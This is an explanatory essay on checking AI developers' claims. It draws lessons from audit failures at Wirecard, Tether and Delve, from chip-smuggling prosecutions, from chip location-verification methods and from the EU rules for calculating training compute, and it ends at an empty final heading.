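Wirecard, a German payments company, said partner firms in Asia handled payments for it in countries where it had no licence. A trustee supposedly kept the proceeds in bank accounts for Wirecard. By the end of 2019 the accounts were meant to hold about €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of the company's balance sheet.

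EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY, in its 2016 to 2018 audits, had not checked balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash. It had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate press allegations, reported in April 2020 that it could not get enough evidence to establish whether Wirecard's Asian business was real.

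By then the money had a new trustee and had supposedly been moved to two Philippine banks. While working on the 2019 accounts, EY reached the banks directly. Both replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents bearing their names were false. EY refused to sign off on the accounts, and Wirecard was insolvent within about ten days.

EY called Wirecard an elaborate fraud with participants in several countries, and argued that even very thorough audit work may not expose collusion of that kind. That is true of some frauds, but it is a weak defence of the earlier audits. Wirecard collapsed after the banks were asked directly whether they held its money, which is a routine audit question. In earlier years, EY had received the answer through someone Wirecard had chosen. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties.

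The audit files had contained a warning sign all along, because they had no reply directly from a bank, as there should have been for a sum of this size. A trustee's letter confirms only what the trustee is willing to write. Similarly, a cloud company's invoice that the developer forwards to an attester may be genuine, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmation directly from the cloud company because it came through the client.

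### Tether

Tether issues a digital token and promised to hold one US dollar in reserve for each one. In 2017, when about 440 million tokens were in circulation, doubts about the reserve led Tether to hire an accounting firm, Friedman, to look at its balances as of 15 September. Friedman found enough money to cover the tokens.

According to the New York Attorney General's 2021 settlement with Tether, the company had almost no access to banks for months before it opened one of the accounts, on the morning of Friedman's check. Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange under the same management, then moved about $382 million into the account, and Friedman checked the balance that evening. On 1 November of the following year, Tether published a letter from a bank in the Bahamas about its balance. The next day, it began to move hundreds of millions of dollars from its account to Bitfinex.

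Friedman's figure was correct, because the $382 million was in the account when the firm looked, and Friedman did not present its work as an audit. But holders of the token needed to know about every day on which they might want their money back. Friedman sampled only one day, which Tether had picked and knew about beforehand.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, later examined a 26-month period between 2016 and 2018. It found that Tether held enough ordinary currency in its accounts on only 27.6% of the days. An accountant who had picked one day at random would therefore have had a 72% chance of finding a shortfall, and three random days would have raised that to about 98%. (The bad days probably came in long runs, so the three would have to be well apart.)

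Tether settled with both authorities without admitting or denying their findings. It objected that neither had found the tokens to be unbacked, only that the reserves were not always held as cash in an account under Tether's own name. This may be right, but a reader of the 2017 report would have assumed that Tether normally held them that way. The date Tether opened the account and its balance the day before would have corrected that impression.

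### Delve

The most recent case is an unproven allegation against Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for the AICPA's SOC 2 examinations. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and passing them to audit firms that signed without checking (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*).

The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to draft reports on its clients. DeepDelver examined 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, and found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493 of those reports. Many accounts have since overstated this finding. For example, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical, but DeepDelver counted reports that shared one sentence. The shared sentence would be weak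 evidence on its own, since clients of one software company may well start from the same standard text.

The 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and results in all of them. In every report, the auditor supposedly could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had significantly changed its key personnel or lost a customer. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer over its few months of review, the chance that all 259 would do so is only about 7%.

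One control was that the company carries insurance against cyber attacks. The stated reason for not testing it was that no attack had occurred, but an auditor can check whether a policy exists without waiting for an attack. Some drafts also contained the auditor's final conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its business.

Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue reports, that licensed auditors independently test the controls and sign the results, and that overlapping language is expected when many clients adopt a standard set of controls. Delve has since called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the chief executive blames a malicious actor who bought the service under false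 pretences to take company data.

Standardisation is a poor explanation for identical findings about what happened at 259 different companies, though it could reasonably explain identical lists of controls. Delve argues more convincingly that the leaked files were drafts, which auditors could still have changed. DeepDelver replies that the final reports for clients such as Ziina and Cluely had the same text as the drafts. That comparison covers far fewer reports than the leak does, and it comes from the accuser. But DeepDelver published the files so that others could repeat the counts, and admitted that its own company had adopted policies it knew to be untrue and kept quiet about them to win business.

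The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has parted ways with the company, according to Hindustan Times. Delve's founders have apologised for growing too fast and offered every customer a free new audit, but they still deny that any audit was fake. The AICPA says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and will act against members who broke professional standards, but the notice contains no finding. In late May, Chio called the allegations unproven, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them since.

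Accounting firms in the United States review one another's work, and in May the AICPA sent their reviewers new guidance on SOC 2. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), work that is not designed around a client's own risks, and so produces identical reports and testing procedures, does not meet professional standards. The guidance warns that a single file is often not enough to reveal the problem. Reviewers who see signs of risk may compare several reports, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

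This is a problem for a relying party, who normally receives only one report. Any of the 259 reports would have looked unremarkable by itself, apart from an occasional missing word. Customers of several Delve clients could have compared the reports they received, but SOC 2 reports are confidential and few readers would have thought to compare them.

### Five questions for any attestation

GAO's *Report Content*, a standard for government auditors in the United States, calls on them to state clearly their sources, methods and assumptions, along with any limits in the data, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the evidence. Few attestations of AI claims are likely to include this much detail, so the relying party may have to ask the attester for it.

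1. Where did the evidence come from? Ask who created each record, and count records from the same team as one source. For a compute total, a developer's job log and a power company's bill are two sources, while the log and a summary of the log are one.

2. Did the attester get it directly? Find out who supplied the contact details and whose hands the reply passed through. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends asking what the auditor has access to and at what stage, and whether the auditor designed the tests. An attester who received a finished conclusion to sign will find these hard to answer.

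3. Which dates does it cover, and who chose them? If the answer is a single day that the developer knew about in advance, ask for the same figure a week earlier and a week later.

4. What did the attester exclude? Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's advice to companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, suggests checking whether the systems the reader depends on are in scope or carved out. With training compute, the likely exclusions are failed runs, rented clusters and work that a second model shares. If the attestation has no list of exclusions, the reader should ask for one before assuming that nothing is missing.

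5. Could the text describe another client? Cover the developer's name and read it again. Real work leaves particulars behind, such as the number of chips in a named building, a week in which a meter failed, or the two jobs out of 40 that did not match their invoices. A long report with no exceptions and no such details may still be honest, but the reader should ask to see the working papers for one test, chosen by the reader.

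## Establishing where the chips are

The developer's total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP depends on a count of 5,000 chips. If 6,500 chips had worked at the same rate for the same 46 days, the total would have been 1.04 × 10^25, putting the model in the stricter European class. An attester therefore needs to know how many chips the developer had and where they were before looking at what they computed. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies usually buy eight to a server, so 5,000 would fill 625 servers.

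### The papers behind an inventory

Servers pass through several hands on the way to a data centre, and most of the transfers leave a document behind.

| Paper | Who creates it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Someone ordered this many servers on this date | Whether they arrived, and for whom the buyer was buying |
| End-user statement | Buyer, or the company that will run the chips | Someone signed a promise about who will use the chips and where | Whether the promise is true |
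| Export filing | Exporter or its freight agent | The exporter declared these goods, this value and this destination to the government | The real contents, and any later journey |
| Serial-number list | Manufacturer | These chips exist, and this customer bought them first | Where they are now |
| Delivery receipt | Whoever takes in the boxes | Boxes reached an address on a date | What was in them, and how long they stayed |
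| Data-centre lease | Landlord and tenant | The tenant has the right to a certain space and power supply | Whether there is anything in the building |

The buyer writes or signs four of the six, so the serial-number list is the best place to start. The manufacturer compiles it at the factory, usually before anyone has a reason to lie about where the chips went. The attester should get the list directly from the manufacturer, for the same reason that EY should have written directly to Wirecard's banks.

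The end-user statement is probably the weakest evidence of where chips are, although export controls depend on it heavily. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, so a seller has to know who will use them. Only the buyer can tell the seller this, and the buyer would gain from a false answer. Even a buyer who signs the statement sincerely may resell the servers a month later.

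The power capacity in a lease allows a rough check on how many servers a site can run. A server with eight recent GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, so 625 of them need more than 6 megawatts before cooling. If the lease provides 2 megawatts, most of the servers are somewhere else or switched off.

Export papers fail in much the same way as bills of lading because officials mostly see the shipper's own description. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying Nvidia chips from an American supplier and lying on the shipping documents. He travelled to North Carolina to look at one batch, then sent paperwork describing the chips as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.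 The batch went to Singapore and from there, without a licence, to Hong Kong. A delivery receipt from Singapore could have been genuine and still not shown where the chips ended up.

A diverted server makes two inventories wrong. The company that supposedly holds it lists chips it does not have (an error of existence), while the company that actually runs it has chips that nobody has recorded under its name (an error of completeness). Export officials mostly look for missing chips. A regulator who suspects a developer of understating its compute needs to look for unrecorded chips, which visits to the developer's declared data centres will not find.

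*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than trying to detect secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so officials could record each one at the factory and monitor it afterwards. This would reveal an undeclared data centre indirectly, because its chips would be missing from where they were supposed to be. It would do little about chips that left the factory before tracking began.

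### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran sales from its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department's press release on the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, does not name the manufacturer and describes every fact in it as an allegation.

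Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") order servers in Company-1's name. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.

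Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the prosecutors, at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At an assumed price of $400,000 for a server with eight chips, those shipments would have contained about 10,000 chips, twice as many as the developer's run needed.

On this account, most of the paperwork was true. Company-1 ordered the servers and took delivery of them, so an attester who matched purchase orders to invoices, and invoices to delivery receipts, would have found no discrepancies. The attester could not have detected the main lie, which was about the end user, from any of those documents.

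Visits did not expose the scheme straight away either. Prosecutors say that by the time the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the replicas and their boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this second staging to December 2025 and adds, also from the indictment, that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

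The claim that the chips were in storage might have made an inspector suspicious even if they didn't open the hardware. AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out, so a real cloud company would rarely leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes. An inspector could have asked which data centre would house them, then checked with its landlord.

### What Sun's plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The plea settles his own guilt and makes it very hard to argue that no scheme existed, because a conspiracy requires at least two people.

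Sun's plea does not prove who else took part. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw denies the charges and Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will testify, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. If he testifies against Liaw, a jury will have to weigh his interest in a lighter sentence. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' figures of $2.5 billion and $510 million, and no defendant has publicly admitted them.

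Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company says the alleged conduct breached its policies and controls, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. This is consistent with the charges, in which prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception.

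If the allegations are true, an attester who asked the manufacturer for confirmation could not have relied on even an honest reply, because the compliance team would have repeated what the salesmen at the same company had told it about the servers.

### Taiwan's indictment

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a similar case in August 2026. They charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

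Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information to get around the export rules. A fake website can easily deceive even a careful reviewer, because one who looks up an unfamiliar end user instead of relying on the contact details in the file will find the forger's page.

Prosecutors describe an Nvidia manager as the key figure who authorised the release of the chips. They also refer to a rule that company staff must visit the client when a purchase exceeds eight high-end servers. The Japanese route carried exactly eight, which may be a coincidence. Even if it is, buyers who know the threshold can avoid a visit by splitting their orders, so it would be better to visit some small buyers at random too.

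### Stickers are documents

A visitor who compares the serial numbers on server stickers with a list is checking records, much like comparing an invoice with a ledger, and has not inspected the servers. The manufacturer prints the stickers, and anyone with a hair dryer can move them. Every sticker could match the list even if the room contained no working chips.

Labels can also hide real chips. In a case related to Hsu's, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". They accuse another man of helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. Covering Katy News reports both as charges, not convictions. An inspection is only as reliable as the inspector, so the party being inspected should not choose who does it.

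To get past the labels, a check has to make the chip do something that a replica cannot.

### Switching on a random sample

The simplest test is to turn some servers on. The inspector brings the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, picks servers from it at random on the day, and has the operator connect them to power. The inspector starts each server from the inspector's own drive, because the operator's software could report any model and serial number. The inspector then runs a calculation that a genuine chip can finish within a known time and a cheaper chip cannot.

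The accuracy of this check depends on how many servers are sampled. If a fifth of 625 servers were replicas, switching on 14 at random would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. In the warehouse that the American prosecutors describe, the real servers had already been removed, so switching on any one of those left would have exposed a replica.

The main practical difficulty is supplying enough electricity. An ordinary warehouse cannot run many 10-kilowatt machines, and some recent servers also need liquid cooling, so the inspector may have to accompany the sample to a data centre.

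Switching a server on also proves only that it is there that day. An operator with two sites and enough notice could truck the same machines from one to the other, much as Tether borrowed its reserve for the morning of the accountant's check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the operator can move the machines before the inspectors arrive. An attester could reduce the problem further by inspecting all of a company's sites on the same day.

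### Questioning a key inside the chip

Some newer chips contain a private key, a secret number unique to that chip. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which can be used to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. The attester sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it, and the attester checks the signature against the public key. A replica fails this check because it lacks the private key. The operator cannot reuse an old signature because the number is different each time.

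The chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible, so the accuracy of the test depends on how well the chip protects its key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from a laptop anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart identify key protection as the main security issue, and think these location checks would probably need chips that resist tampering better or a second processor added beside existing ones.

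The operator could also use an easier trick that doesn't require tampering with the key. When an inspector in the warehouse plugs a cable into a replica, a hidden internet link could pass the inspector's question to the real chip in China and return a valid signature. The signature would show that the chip exists and that the operator can still reach it, but not that it is in the building.

### Timing the answer

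However, the relay takes time, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond between sending the question and receiving the answer allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a new random number and receives the signed answer 3 milliseconds later. If the signal travelled over fibre, the chip must be within 300 km. The chip is not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a round trip would take 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If several trusted computers in different cities time the same chip, each measurement gives a circle that the chip must be inside, and the overlap of the circles narrows down the area.

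An operator can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed the answer up. Unintended delays have the same effect. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign and the attester does not allow for this, the circle's radius grows by 100 km. Network congestion also widens the circle, so the attester would normally ask many times and use the fastest answer.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This figure is second-hand, from a Tech Times article cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A 20-mile radius around central Singapore includes the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. The method can easily distinguish chips in Malaysia from chips in mainland China, which is what export officials mostly need, but it can't confirm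 that 5,000 chips are in the building the developer leases rather than one ten miles away.

Besides requiring no travel, timing has a clear advantage over a visit because the attester can repeat it every day at almost no cost, and so can support a claim about a whole quarter. A chip that responds from near Singapore every morning would have very little time to do useful work in China between checks. A Chinese customer could still rent the chip over the internet and use it heavily, since a location check cannot show who is using a chip.

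This assumes that the key is still secret. With a stolen key, a small computer near Singapore could answer promptly for a chip that left months ago.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system. When Nvidia first announced the software, it was opt-in and customers installed it themselves, mainly to watch for faults and wasted power. According to a technical post from Nvidia in May 2026, the current version runs a small program on each server that sends measurements to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and it uses cryptography to check the integrity of the GPUs.

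On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nobody outside the company has checked the 100,000 figure, and Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a total number of GPUs to compare it with. Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to operators who refuse.

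It is not entirely clear how the software determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses signal delay and measurements from the server. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified the method it will use in audits. TechSpot wrote that the earlier version could "pinpoint" each GPU, which is too strong if the method is signal delay.

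TecnoAndroid also reports that the software collects data from three generations of chips but confirms identity cryptographically only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hsu smuggled H100s and H200s, which are also two of the three models listed in the Super Micro indictment. Both belong to the older Hopper generation, so an attester would have only the server's own report of what is inside it.

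The customer installs the program and can presumably remove it, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off. A smuggler would not leave it running in China, so the attester has to treat a missing report as a failure. If 625 servers are on the list and 600 report, the attester should count the other 25 as missing until someone finds them, even though a broken network cable could produce the same gap.

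Fleet Intelligence records come from outside the developer, which makes them better than the developer's own asset register. Nvidia is not neutral, though, because it earns money from every chip it sells and one of its managers is among the accused in Taiwan.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a check of this sort. When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said that the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that the Nvidia representatives who worked with him on technical questions disagreed in private. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite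 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster concedes that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is better evidence than his recollection, because a company is unlikely to demand something from its customers that it believes is impossible.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the act needed to be included. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

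The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The text that a House committee passed in March would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms. Rehman quotes one of them, "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. An auditor could satisfy that wording by arriving on schedule and reading the stickers.

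Newsroom America lists the options in the draft as inspections, signals from the chip, and attestations by companies. With an attestation, a company could report where its chips are in a signed statement. Company-1 allegedly supplied false records of that kind. If Commerce accepts attestations alone, the new law would add very little to the end-user statement.

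## Working out training compute from records

To calculate how much compute a developer used, an attester needs records of the training run, because a list of the developer's chips shows only how much it could have used. One standard calculation is based on the model and its data, and the other on the hardware. The European Commission (2025) gives both in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* and lets developers use either.

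### Two routes to one total

The first calculation estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backward to find how each parameter should change then takes about four more.

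Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second calculation is number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for what a chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models.

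Suppose the developer trained this model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10^14 operations) per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips do about 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second, so they need about 53 days to reach 1.8 × 10^25 operations. An attester would do the reverse, using the 53 days in the log to calculate the total number of operations.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. At the earlier figure of 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, each H100 draws 1.25 kilowatts. With another 20% for cooling and electrical losses, the total is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 15 megawatts for the cluster. Over 53 days, the cluster would use about 19 gigawatt-hours. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use such data to check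 the other two totals.

The first formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the first formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

Using the wrong number of parameters can cause a much larger error. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the example model had 200 billion parameters but used only 20 billion for each token, training it would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the first answer.

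### The record behind each number

| Input | Record | Who could alter it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Configuration file, saved model file | Developer's engineers | Confusing total with active parameters |
| Training tokens | Training log | Developer's engineers | Counting data once when the run used it many times |
| Chips and hours | Scheduler log, cloud invoice | Whoever runs the cluster; for the invoice, the cloud company | An invoice covers hours the developer reserved, even if the chips sat idle |
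| Peak speed | Manufacturer's data sheet | Nobody at the developer | Using the figure for the wrong number format |
| Utilisation | Training log, monitoring system | Developer's engineers | Threefold uncertainty if the attester has only the usual range |
| Electricity | Power bill, meter readings | Power company, or a landlord who resells the power | The assumed power per chip, and other tenants on the same meter |

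An attester can easily check the parameter count against the size of the model's saved file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes. The token count needs more care because a model can train on the same data more than once. One model in the European Commission's worked examples went through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. A developer that reported only the size of the data set would understate that total by a factor of 164.

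The hardware calculation depends on the number format. The chip's peak of 989 teraFLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally. If an 8-bit run reaches 40% of the 8-bit peak, an attester who applies that 40% to the 16-bit peak will get about half the true total.

Utilisation is the least reliable input. The "GPU utilisation" figure that monitoring tools often report measures the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, so it can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 40% of peak speed.

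Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model, multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 and by the number of parameters, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If an attester puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the chips, peak speed and time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The hardware and model totals then agree because they are the same calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both totals so that regulators can compare them, but the comparison is of little use unless the utilisation figure comes from another source.

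Without a reliable utilisation figure, the attester can still use the invoice to estimate a range for training compute. The example run took about 12.7 million chip-hours, which at 20% to 60% utilisation gives between 9 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The invoice alone therefore cannot establish whether the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but it does make some claims hard to believe. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP for those hours, that would imply about 18% utilisation, just below the usual range, and the attester should ask why it was so low.

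Honest estimates also differ. For 23 models where both calculations were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found at most about a twofold gap. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which seems far too lenient if honest estimates rarely differ by more than twofold.

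They also propose that regulators settle borderline cases with the geometric mean of the two totals. Suppose the hardware records imply 1.4 × 10^25 and the model's configuration implies 7 × 10^24. The geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, though neither set of records supports that number. (The study's annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference at these sizes.) An attester would do better to find out why the totals differ, since a missing training phase could easily explain a twofold gap.

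Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates will not expose fraud if the developer supplies all the inputs. They would like regulators to get data from cloud companies, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission has little power to demand it. An attester hired by the developer can get this data more easily, because the developer can authorise the cloud company to send it directly to the attester. If the developer owns its cluster or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company, the power bill may be the only record from an outside party.

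### What the Commission counts

The attester also needs a rule for which operations to count. The European Commission's general rule for deciding whether a model falls into the stricter class is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also lists examples of compute that developers may leave out.

Recomputation does not count toward the reportable total. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. If it repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A run with a reportable total of 1.8 × 10^25 operations would then perform 2.4 × 10^25, and an attester who works from counters that record every operation has to subtract the difference.

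Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research, but does not mention training runs that fail and start again. Suppose the example run goes wrong after ten days, when it has used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the engineers delete everything and start over with better settings, the failed run has probably given them only a lesson, so its compute would not count. Erben and colleagues would also exclude such abandoned work. If the engineers continue from a copy of the model saved on day eight, the compute from those eight days contributed to the finished model and should count. To tell the two cases apart, the attester can check the log for which saved copy, if any, the new run loaded. Ordinary hardware faults matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and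 Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, can change the total a lot. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any discarded samples, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Suppose that one trillion of the example's 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and that the developer selected them from ten trillion generated by a model of the same size. Generating text takes only the forward calculation, at two operations per parameter per token, so generating the ten trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the trillion it kept takes only 1.2 × 10^24. Counting generation raises the total from 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25, although the developer could exclude the extra 4 × 10^24 by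 publishing the data. Adding the same amount to a model reported at 8 × 10^24 would put it well over the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues would rather not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They argue that the number of discarded samples varies too much to measure consistently, and that the rule shouldn't treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. They are right that measurement is difficult, particularly when another company generated the data and holds the only logs of what it discarded. But the Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of training compute, and leaving it out would remove almost a fifth of the total in this example.

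Later training causes a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, says the long initial run accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages, especially training for reasoning. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta spent the equivalent of about 1% of Llama 3's initial compute on one later stage, supervised fine-tuning, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute budget on later training.

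In reinforcement learning, a common form of later training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the software adjusts it according to how well they went. Producing the attempts can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to train on that move. An attester who counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The developer should therefore list every stage, with a separate calculation for each.

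The Commission also excludes evaluations, the training of auxiliary models used to score a model's answers, and the training of any parent model whose outputs are used to train a smaller student model. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent and report only a small fraction of that for the student. The student's total would be correct under the rule, so the attestation should record that a parent exists.

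The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a model reported at 8 × 10^24, the true total could then be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. An attester who confirms that the figure is "within the permitted margin" therefore hasn't established that the model is below the threshold. To do that, the attester would need a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 or a narrower margin. The Commission allows 30% partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete, so an attester with the finished records has less need of so wide a margin.

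### Showing that a run did not happen

The records of a training run can support a claim that it used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A claim that no run exceeded 10^25 FLOP is about every run the developer made, so proving it requires complete records. A single log of a larger run can disprove the claim, but logs of small runs cannot prove it, however many there are, because a larger run may be missing from the records.

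The developer's claim to be under the European threshold is also partly a claim that the model had no training beyond what the records show. An attester can show that a model used at least 8 × 10^24 FLOP by finding that much work in the records, but to show that it used no more, the attester must also rule out further work on the same model, such as a late round of reinforcement learning on a rented cluster. This requires complete records for that model, though not for the whole company.

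Researchers who study AI treaties also find negative claims difficult to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume the worst, including secret military work and governments that cheat. A regulator dealing with an ordinary company can accept weaker evidence, but still has to ask where an unrecorded run could have taken place.

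### Compute accounting

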